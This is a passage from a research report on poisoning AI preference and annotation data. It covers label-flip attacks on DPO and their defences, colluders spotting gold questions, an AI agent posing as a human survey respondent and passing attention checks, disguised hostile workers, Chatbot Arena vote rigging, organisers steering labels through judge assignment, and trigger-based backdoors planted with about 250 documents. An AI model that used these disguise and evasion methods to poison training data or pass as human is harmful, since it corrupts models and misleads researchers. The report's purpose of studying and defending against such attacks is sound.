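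Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no choice of K reversals can succeed. One condition uses μ, the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If no shift is longer than B, then K reversals can't cancel a pull longer than B√(K + μK(K − 1)). For 100 reversals, this limit is 10B at μ = 0, 46B at μ = 0.2 and 100B at μ = 1. Varied data is therefore harder to poison. But a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons can bring μ close to 1, so this condition may offer little reassurance about a large dataset.

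These conditions are all necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that an attack exists. Finding the smallest successful set of reversals is computationally hard in general. But in a small test on 50 real comparisons, Yang and colleagues chose a target that seven reversals could reach, and both of their search methods found exactly those seven.

A poisoner who writes new comparisons has more freedom. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can add comparisons with almost any features to an honest dataset of n pairs. For DPO with log-linear models, they construct an attack in which the number of added comparisons grows roughly in proportion to n. Yang and colleagues describe this as proof that the number of pairs the attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the dataset.

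It has not been proved that the amount of injected poison must grow with the dataset. The construction shows how many added pairs are enough, but a cleverer attack might need fewer. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum, but it has the form X − n, where X depends on how far the target is from the starting model and n is the number of honest pairs, so it falls as the honest dataset grows. If the regularisation strength is 1 and the target is a distance of 10 away, X is about 360 (ignoring the attacker's tolerance), and the minimum is negative for any dataset larger than that. They acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous. Experiments on full language models are a better guide to how much poison an attack needs.

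### Defending DPO against chosen reversals

Later in 2026, the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, used the fixed shift to design a defence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* ranks every comparison by the length of the shift that reversing its label would cause. The ranking doesn't depend on which label a comparison currently has, so a poisoner can't alter it by reversing labels. The method, called trimming in this report, removes the K highest-ranked comparisons and trains on the rest, without trying to work out which labels are false.

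The proof gives a limit on how far the trained model can stray from one trained on clean data. One part of the limit accounts for the reversed comparisons that survive trimming, and the other for the honest comparisons that trimming discards. The limit holds for any choice of up to K reversals, even by someone who knows the defence. But the company has to supply K. If it guesses too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it guesses too high, it discards good data.

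In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They present this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured each model's divergence from one trained on the clean data, where 0 means no difference. Some versions also add regularisation, a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

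| Training method | No reversals | Random reversals | Reversals with the largest shifts | Reversals aimed at a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

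With ordinary DPO, targeted reversals did seven times as much damage as the same number of random ones. This is good evidence that the cumulative effect of shifts matters on real preference data, at least for log-linear models.

Trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 against the attack on the largest shifts. It worked this well because the attack and the defence used the same ranking, so trimming removed every reversed label. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and trimming clean data by the same amount gives the same figure.

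The targeted attack is the more realistic test of an adaptive poisoner. Trimming removed only 42% of the comparisons this attack had reversed, and trimming alone was worse than no defence. Regularisation alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it slightly further, to 0.118. Two older methods, designed for changes in the mix of data, did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107, but they diverged by about 0.09 even with no attack.

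The correction for random noise assumes that chance reverses each label independently at a known rate. On random reversals it was by far the best method, with a quarter of ordinary DPO's divergence, but on targeted reversals it was the worst, with almost four times ordinary DPO's divergence. The way it scales labels may explain the difference. At a 30% noise rate, random reversals shrink the average honest signal to 40% of its strength, so the correction multiplies it by 2.5. It also multiplies the shift from every reversed label by 2.5, including shifts that a poisoner has made point in the same direction. A company that applies this correction to poisoned data as if it were ordinary noise could therefore make the attack stronger.

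Annotators are more likely to mount smaller attacks. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues took 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and reversed 5% of them in a targeted way. At that level, the regularised defences did worse than ordinary DPO, diverging by 0.024 to 0.039 compared with 0.010 to 0.015 (on a different scale from the table). At 20% and 30%, they did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets.

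A 5% attack could still do harm. The goal in these experiments was to push the whole model in the opposite direction from the honest data, and 5% of the labels can't do that. Divergence also averages over prompts of every kind, so a poisoner could change a model's answers on one rare subject and barely change the divergence.

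## Experiments in which respondents recognise or pass the checks

The pass probabilities for gold questions were calculated on the assumption that annotators can't tell which questions are gold. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) tested that assumption on real crowdsourcing data in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*.

Because gold questions are expensive, companies write a small set and show the same ones to many workers. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers flag gold questions when a small set leads to repeats. Checco and colleagues asked how reliably colluding workers could identify gold questions by pooling what they had seen.

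### Telling gold questions from ordinary ones

The initial calculation was for a job of 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, in which every worker colludes. After 50 workers had taken part, the chance of recognising a gold question was above 99.9%. Colluders did much worse when gold questions were more plentiful and each worker did more of the job. If gold questions made up more than 16% of items and the average worker answered 30, the chance was under 20% even after a quarter of the work.

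The researchers then replayed the logs of two real jobs, in which workers classified sentences from political texts. One had 29,594 judgements from 336 workers, and an unusually high 12.4% of its questions were gold. The other had 76,183 judgements from 230 workers, with 4.3% gold. In the replay, workers gave their original answers to any question the system flagged as probably gold, and answered the rest at random.

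In both jobs, workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70%, the platform's cutoff for rejecting them. When the researchers reduced either the number of gold questions or the number of judgements per item in the first job, workers eventually had to read only about two questions in ten. An earlier, shorter version of the work, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), reports a gain of up to five times the normal hourly wage. In the second job, workers saved about half their time and their accuracy fell by 4%. They could have kept an acceptable record while guessing on a large share of the ordinary items.

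These results are for the case where every worker colludes. If only one in ten does, the colluding workers see too little of the job to save much time.

Several obvious countermeasures failed or cost too much. Always serving the gold question that workers had seen least often made no significant difference. Collecting more judgements on each ordinary item had a limited effect. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% slowed the colluders, but it would have added 54% to the cost of the job. Flagging workers who answer too fast would also penalise honest workers who are quick. Comparing workers' answers could expose someone who guesses on ordinary items, but not colluders who all follow the same rule.

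Checco and colleagues thought it would be more effective to generate new gold questions continually, or to change how the platform displays items so that colluders can't match them. Both would take substantial redesign. Keeping a smaller group of workers for longer also helps, because they see fewer repeated gold questions between them. But it gives each worker more influence over the dataset, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to limit that influence when they can't vet their labellers.

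### What workers did when they knew

The replay assumed that workers would use the flags to avoid work, but in a live experiment they didn't. Checco and colleagues recruited 244 workers from 46 countries to sort product reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group saw no flags, and another saw a flag on every gold question. For a third group, the flags were unreliable and missed a third of the gold questions.

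Workers with reliable flags spent longer on the flagged questions without neglecting the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without flags, and the two groups took about the same time overall. After the first three pages, which gave them a chance to test the flags, they got 92% of ordinary questions right, compared with 64% for workers without flags. The researchers suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. Workers with unreliable flags performed much like those with none.

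This is evidence that many workers would rather do the job well than cheat, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The group without flags reportedly got 66% of ordinary questions and 82% of gold questions right. With four ordinary questions for every gold one, that averages about 69%, well below the 79.4% reported per page. The workers also knew they were in an experiment, and the person who set the task had given them the flags.

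Recognising gold questions saves a cheat time, but for a poisoner it removes the risk of being caught by questions on the chosen subject. In the earlier example, a poisoner who reversed their answers to five of the 20 gold questions had an 11% chance of passing. If they recognised those five and answered them honestly, they would have the same 99.7% chance as any other annotator who is 95% accurate. A poisoner whose subject is missing from the gold set gains nothing from recognising the questions, because they would pass anyway.

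A lone poisoner couldn't collect enough information to do this, but cheats have a financial reason to build and share such a system, and a poisoner could join them. A poisoner who used it wouldn't necessarily look careless, because the workers with reliable flags were more accurate than those without.

### An AI respondent that passes attention checks

A respondent who can answer every check correctly doesn't need to find out which questions are checks. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. Westwood assigned it an age, education, income and other traits for each run, and it tracked its earlier answers to stay consistent. Its instructions didn't cover individual questions.

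Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, which tested whether it followed instructions, understood a passage or reasoned correctly. The agent took each check 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. The published abstract, reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), gives the same figures. The study's total of 43,800 evaluations covers all 139 questions, including the attention checks.

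The agent also did well on questions designed to expose AI. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. It declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

Westwood then tested whether a short instruction could steer the agent's opinions. Without one, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of its responses. When instructed to avoid negative answers about China, it named China in 11.7%. A partisan instruction moved the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on the party the instruction favoured. The agent's reported party affiliations barely changed.

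He calculated that between 10 and 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. That is roughly 1–3% of the average sample of 1,599 respondents. So few were enough because the race was close and a poll reports a simple average. The figure therefore can't be applied to model training.

The finding more relevant to annotation is that a respondent can be both biased and attentive. Attention checks test whether a respondent has read the question, which the agent always does. The 99.8% figure is for the agent without a political instruction, but nothing in those instructions would make it worse at following directions or reading a passage. Opinion questions also can't serve as gold questions, and neither can close pairs in preference data.

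Westwood generated most of the answers outside the live survey interface, so the pass rate measures what the agent answered, not how human it looked while entering the answers. He compared the agent's responses in two replicated experiments with those of earlier human participants, but he didn't calibrate its answers side by side against a large human sample.

### The survey platforms reply

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that an agent can complete a survey if given a link. They argue that this is a much narrower result than showing that it could remain on a managed platform, where accounts persist from one survey to the next. Such platforms check devices, record each person's behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, so an agent that passes one set of questions would still need a credible account and history.

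They also object that Westwood withheld his code, which is only partly right. According to his manuscript, he published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them to the survey software. But critics would need those scripts to test the agent on a real platform.

Gordon's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* gives the fullest version of the critics' case. Gordon, a co-author of the letter, works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. He argues that fraud is profitable only at scale, and that platforms prevent large-scale fraud by allowing one account per person and limiting how many surveys each person gets. Anyone caught loses their earnings and their account. He adds that Westwood's agent was detectable because it named nearly 75% of US state capitals correctly, far more than most people could.

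Gordon also describes a test in which 125 people took a survey once each and five AI agents took it 25 times each. Prolific's detector told the people and the agents apart every time. Gordon invited Westwood to run his own agent against the detector.

Prolific sells these checks, and in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) its chief executive calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" and advertises a guarantee that pays customers twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. Verasight, another seller, is less dismissive in its reply, *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), and accepts that undetected agents could bias results.

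Prolific also funded a larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found signs of automation in 11–16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer from every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of modern AI. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that he had declined to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that outsiders couldn't verify the results without access to the detector. A researcher who wasn't involved called the study "rigorous".

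The critics may be right despite their financial interest, and their distinction between a survey and a platform is good. But a company's perfect score against five agents it chose is weak evidence of how its checks would perform against an opponent who adapts to them.

### An independent test

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence. They gave a survey containing 12 tests to 211 people in person, to measure how often real humans fail them. They then kept the five tests that many AI agents but few humans failed. Four of these checked how respondents typed, whether they followed instructions that only software could see, and whether they showed unusual abilities. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a commercial bot detector.

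| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents working alone | 100% |
| Commercial AI agents with human help | 67–100% |
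| Six agents whose builders hadn't seen the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose builder had full knowledge of the tests | 0% (on four tests) |

The platform figures don't directly estimate how many respondents were AI agents, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes in text can also fail. Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from that of the people tested in person.

The results support a part of each side's case. Ordinary attention checks were not among the five useful tests, as Westwood would have predicted. But the other signals caught every agent that worked alone, including commercial agents using an extended version of Westwood's instructions, unless its builder knew the tests. That builder could practise on the survey and improve the agent until the tests no longer caught it. (The builder didn't try to get past reCAPTCHA, which is why the result covers four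 tests.)

The agent in the last row of the table is the closest match to an adaptive poisoner. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found the agent less worrying because it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. They recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, object that a defence based on cost won't last, since AI keeps getting cheaper. Researchers also publish their tests, so the builders of agents can see what to fix. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports that one agent already costs about $0.05 per survey, compared with $1.81 for another, although a cheap agent won't necessarily pass the tests.

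Cost is an even weaker defence against a poisoner, who doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's upper estimate would cost $324. Getting 52 accounts accepted on a well-run platform would probably be much harder than paying that, so the critics' argument about lasting identities is stronger than their argument about money.

But those identity checks are meant to confirm that a respondent is a real person with one account. A human poisoner who signs up under their own name and uses their own computer can pass without faking anything, and a long history on the platform will count in their favour.

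### AI-written answers in paid crowd work

Annotators can also stay at the keyboard and copy their answers from a chatbot. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 people in three studies on Prolific in 2025. About 9% submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or other outside help, even though the researchers had tried to deter this. These people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a check that rewards good answers would favour them.

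Detecting such answers from the text alone is difficult. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked language models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys predated ChatGPT, so the researchers counted any answer flagged in them as a false alarm. The best model flagged 6% of answers in the older surveys and 31% in the newer ones, which suggests that AI-written answers did increase. Two more advanced models wrongly flagged over 40% of the older answers.

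Watching how people enter their answers works better, at least for now. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran three commercial browser agents on its surveys in February 2026 and found that the agents had distinctive input patterns, but some of them still got around the surveys' restrictions.

Preference labels contain no text to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much workers' labels have in common beyond what AI-generated labels for the same items would explain. Someone who copies a chatbot's answers therefore gets a low score. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. But a poisoner who judges most items carefully would contribute the same kind of independent information as an honest annotator, so the method would give little reason to suspect them.

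### Counting people who pass

Showing that someone can pass a check is much easier than finding out how many people do. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that odd response times in one of their Prolific datasets might have come from bots. In a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov compared the data with results from a similar task done offline and found no good reason for suspicion. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but showed on video that bots could complete three typical experiments.

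Poisoners in AI annotation would be harder to count than bots. Bots and pasted answers can leave traces in typing or timing, but a person who reads each item and deliberately mislabels a few may leave none. Checco et al. and Westwood showed that respondents can get past gold questions and attention checks, but neither study looked for poisoners on a working AI project. The prevalence studies looked for automation in surveys, so they would have counted a human poisoner who passed their tests as an honest respondent.

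## Experiments on combining labels when workers or organisers are hostile

A poisoner who passes every check can still be outvoted. Suppose three annotators label the same two-choice item and the majority decides. Suppose also that honest annotators are right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently.

| The three annotators | Chance that the majority is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Three honest | 2.8% |
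| Two honest, one who clicks at random | 10% |
| Two honest, one who always lies | 19% |
| One honest, two who agree on the same lie | 100% |

When one of three annotators is a liar, the majority is right only if both honest annotators are right. If each honest annotator is right 90% of the time, this happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Two colluding liars decide the item. With five votes, one liar raises the error rate to about 5%, two raise it to 27%, and three decide the item.

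Colluders also have to be assigned the same item. If two of 100 annotators collude and each item goes to three people at random, both colluders will get the same item about once in every 1,650 items. If ten collude, at least two of them will get the same item 2.6% of the time.

None of these methods helps when an item has only one vote, which is common in preference data. There seems to be no published figure for the share of such items in commercial preference data in general, but the tianpan.co post mentioned earlier says that teams typically send 10–20% of items to more than one person. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, asks visitors to choose between answers from two anonymous models. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site's video comparisons, launched in August 2025, were the first to let several people vote on the same pair.

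If 15% of items get three votes and the rest get one, other annotators will also label about three of the 20 items that a poisoner mislabels. The other 17 labels enter the data unchanged.

### Why agreeing most of the time earns weight

Companies that collect several votes can weight them by each worker's estimated reliability, as the Dawid–Skene method does. In its simplest version, the method gives a worker with estimated accuracy p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 1.4 for someone who is 80% accurate, 3.9 for someone who is 98% accurate, and zero for someone who guesses.

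A hostile worker who agrees with the others on most items therefore gets a high weight, and that weight also applies to the few items they deliberately mislabel. This is how the selective poisoner in the earlier example outweighed two honest workers.

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much hostile workers can gain by disguising their attack. They took three sets of two-choice labels from real crowd workers, added simulated hostile workers, and combined all the labels with the Dawid–Skene method. In the disguised attack, the hostile workers agreed with the others on items whose combined label they had little chance of changing, and lied on items where they had a better chance.

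In one dataset, workers had judged whether the smiles in photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were hostile, the disguised attack changed the final answer on nearly half of the photographs. Hostile workers who answered at random, or who always opposed the likely answer, changed very little. Even two disguised workers alongside 64 honest ones could change more than 10% of the answers. They supplied 250 labels each, under 3% of all the labels. In a test with 5% hostile workers, the Dawid–Skene method rated the disguised ones as highly reliable.

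The damage varied a lot between datasets. On 1,000 tweets with 20 honest labels each, the attack never changed more than 2% of the answers. On pairs of product descriptions with three labels each, it changed at most 30%. It did more damage on the photographs than on the product descriptions, even though the photographs had about eight labels each, so the number of labels can't fully explain the differences.

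The difficulty of the items probably matters as much. Suppose about a quarter of the votes on every item come from people who always lie, a simple majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties. The share of wrong answers then depends heavily on how accurate the honest workers are:

| Votes on each item | Honest workers 90% accurate | Honest workers 75% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 honest, 1 hostile | 15% | 37% |
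| 8 honest, 3 hostile | 4% | 32% |
| 20 honest, 7 hostile | 0.2% | 21% |

Twenty honest votes protect clear items almost completely but give hard ones rather little protection. Preference data tends to be hard. Annotators usually agree on 60–75% of preference comparisons, and two people who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of items.

Miao and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items, the disguised attack still beat the naive ones, but by a smaller margin. Annotators on a commercial project normally can't see each other's labels, so "nearly half" is best read as a worst case. However, this attacker wanted to change as many answers as possible, and a poisoner targeting one subject would need to change far fewer. The only defence in the experiment was the Dawid–Skene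 aggregation method.

### Ratings on a scale, and two defences

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on the combined numerical ratings of chosen items. It used one synthetic dataset and two real ones, and made 5–30% of the workers hostile. In one real dataset, 38 people had rated how strongly 700 short texts expressed an emotion, from −100 to 100. The attacker wanted to distort the combined ratings of 60 of the texts.

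The two aggregation methods under attack give more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the combined result. The hostile workers kept their ratings within the range of the honest ones, and did not try to shift the results for some target items when they had little chance of succeeding. When 20% of the workers were hostile, they received higher weights than the honest workers.

With 10% hostile workers, the paper reports an average squared error of 93.69 on the emotion ratings, so the typical shift was a little under 10 points on a 200-point scale. This was still much larger than the shift from hostile workers who gave random ratings.

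Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of each item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the combined ratings most. Both reduced the damage considerably. The second worked better, but it requires knowing how many workers are hostile. The first doesn't require this but is weaker when many workers are hostile. With 30% hostile workers, it still left a typical error of nearly 4 degrees in a set of temperature forecasts.

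These results are encouraging, but the hostile workers in these tests had optimised their ratings against the undefended methods and didn't adapt to the defences. The second defence is still interesting because it measures a worker's influence instead of their accuracy. A disguised poisoner can have both high accuracy and high influence, although a productive honest expert can too.

### Apathetic and hostile votes on a public ranking

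Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a score for each AI model to all the votes at once, so it relies on many comparisons and doesn't need several votes on any one of them. The votes are preference data, and the site shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, compared careless and hostile voting on this site. They took 55,000 public votes, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and recalculated it after changing some votes to imitate either apathetic voters, who chose at random, or adversarial voters, who always favoured one target model.

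| Target model | Original rank | With 10% apathetic votes | With 10% adversarial votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 or 30 |

(For the last result, the paper prints a rank of 28 but a gain of nine places, which would be 30.)

According to the paper's abstract, 10% poor votes of either kind can move a model by as many as five places. That is right for apathetic votes, but adversarial votes moved two of the three models by more than five. Adversarial votes also raised all three models, while apathetic votes raised one and lowered another. Chance plays some part too, because one of the models fell two places with only 1% adversarial votes.

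Careless and hostile votes are both hard to find afterwards. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to evaluate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and as much time as they liked. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people and is zero when they agree no more than chance would predict, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. If careful people agree this little, low agreement on single items can't identify careless or hostile voters. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models, since people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

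*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with help from the site's developers, tested a roughly similar check, which flags users whose votes would be very unlikely from an ordinary user. The check caught hostile voters who chose at random whenever their target model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking in these other comparisons. The same disguise worked against the Dawid–Skene method, and it is easier here because the public ranking shows everyone what ordinary users prefer.

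The site could catch such voters by publishing a slightly altered ranking, since they would copy the alterations. Larger alterations catch more of them but also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 hostile votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also reports that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. In January 2025 the site's team knew of no real attempts.

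The site, later called LMArena and then Arena, had bot protection, limits on the number of votes and a check for malicious users, but in October 2024 Zhao and colleagues used a program to get 100 votes past its bot detection. They chose "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking. By January 2025 the developers were adding stronger bot checks and user logins. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts meant to reveal which model is answering, which make up less than 4%.

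In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes these users' votes as arbitrary, which fits apathetic voters better than hostile ones. A hostile voter who imitates ordinary preferences might still pass the filter. The changelog lists no new filter against manipulation between late April and late October 2026, although a site may have good reasons not to announce one.

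Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before the site ranks a model. A few hundred hostile votes can therefore matter when a model is new and has few votes.

### Honest judgments, chosen by the organiser

A ranking can also be skewed even when nobody casts a false vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies had privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In its *Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that this bias fades quickly as fresh votes arrive. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes.

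In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study an organiser who tries to steer a model and controls only which person judges which item. Suppose one annotator is strict about medical answers and lenient about political ones, and another is the reverse. If one judges a medical answer and the other a political one, the organiser can get two strict judgments or two lenient ones by swapping their tasks. Either way, both annotators answer truthfully and do the same amount of work.

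A little algebra shows which differences between people the organiser can use. Write person i's expected judgment of item p as aᵢ + bₚ + cᵢₚ. Here aᵢ is the person's general strictness, bₚ is how unsafe the item looks to people on average, and cᵢₚ is this person's particular reaction to this item. If person i judges rᵢ items and kₚ people judge item p, the expected judgments add up to

Σ rᵢaᵢ + Σ kₚbₚ + Σ cᵢₚ, with the last sum taken over the assigned pairs

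The project's rules fix every rᵢ and kₚ, so the organiser can't change the first two sums, for example by giving strict people more work. The organiser can change only the last sum, which depends on people disagreeing about particular kinds of item.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer tested this on recorded judgments. For the text experiments, 104 or 144 people had judged whether an AI system's answers were safe. The organiser saw people's past judgments but not their judgments of the training items, and chose three people for each item while keeping workloads and demographic balance fixed. The researchers then trained a small language model on the average judgments and compared how many new answers it flagged as unsafe with how many were flagged by models trained on six neutral assignments.

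| Text experiment | Change in share flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350-item dataset, first split | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350-item dataset, second split | +5.0 points | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 990-item dataset, 144 training items | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990-item dataset, 432 training items | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result is large, but the others are far smaller. The interval for the second split barely excludes zero, and its statistical significance depends on the method used to calculate the uncertainty. The last interval includes zero. In an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments, the last estimate was −5.5 points, in the opposite direction from the one the organiser wanted. Most of the difference between the two estimates came from the choice of neutral assignments, so chance variation among honest assignments can matter as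 much as deliberate steering.

Road-hazard ratings gave steadier results. Forty-eight people had rated video clips, and the organiser again chose three of them for each of 288 training clips. Steering upwards raised the trained model's ratings of new clips by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.5. Both intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. The share of clips that the model rated as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

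The researchers also shuffled which clips each person's past opinions were matched to. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to roughly zero. The algebra predicts this, because shuffling preserves each person's general strictness but removes the information about what they are strict about.

Fixing half of the assignments by a neutral rule that ignored everyone's judgments reduced the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, and the project still collected all 864 ratings. This is a substantial improvement for little extra effort, but the organiser kept some influence through the other half, and the researchers tested the rule only on the videos. Another rule set how many items each person judged from each content group. It reduced the gap on the videos but not on the text, where the main estimates showed a slightly larger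 gap and their intervals included zero.

An organiser who chooses the judges can have almost as much power over the result as someone who falsifies their answers. Liu, Guo and Conitzer set 120 targets for the text data, most of which specified the majority answer on every item, and calculated the fewest changes needed to reach each one, assuming full knowledge of the judgments. No permitted assignment of judges could reach 29 of the targets. For the 87 that were reachable and required some change, the organiser needed between one and two new assignments for every label that a liar would have had to reverse.

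Checks on workers can't reveal that an organiser has biased the labels by choosing who labels which item, because the workers have done nothing wrong. They answer gold questions correctly and give the same answer when an item is repeated. A second reviewer who questions a label will find that the annotator meant it. Agreement scores may even rise, because the organiser has an incentive to assign like-minded people to the same item. Better aggregation doesn't help either, since it combines only the judgments that the organiser chose to collect. The evidence is in the record of who received which item, which people doing ordinary quality control have little reason to examine.

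The finished model may show signs of steering. In the original comparisons on the 990-item dataset, the steered models were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to rank a randomly chosen unsafe answer above a safe one. But to measure that difference, a company would need independent judgments and a model trained on neutral assignments.

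## Training experiments on how little poisoned feedback is enough

A poisoner who gets bad labels past the checks still needs enough of them to change the model. To find out how many, researchers train some models on clean data and others on data they have poisoned themselves. They then measure the planted behaviour, usually as an attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the response the poisoner wanted. They also measure the model's ordinary performance on prompts without the trigger.

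Quality statistics track ordinary performance, which can look normal even when the training data is poisoned. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment on preference data. A reward model trained on clean data matched people's choices on new comparisons 73.1% of the time, and one trained with 10% of the data poisoned matched them 74.1% of the time. But on prompts containing the trigger, poisoning reduced the match rate from 73.3% to 27.2%, so the poisoned model usually gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected.

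### Count and share

Most early studies reported the amount of poison as a fraction of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that fraction, larger datasets are safer, because a poisoner has to corrupt more examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

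The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was no better protected, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

In a second test, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

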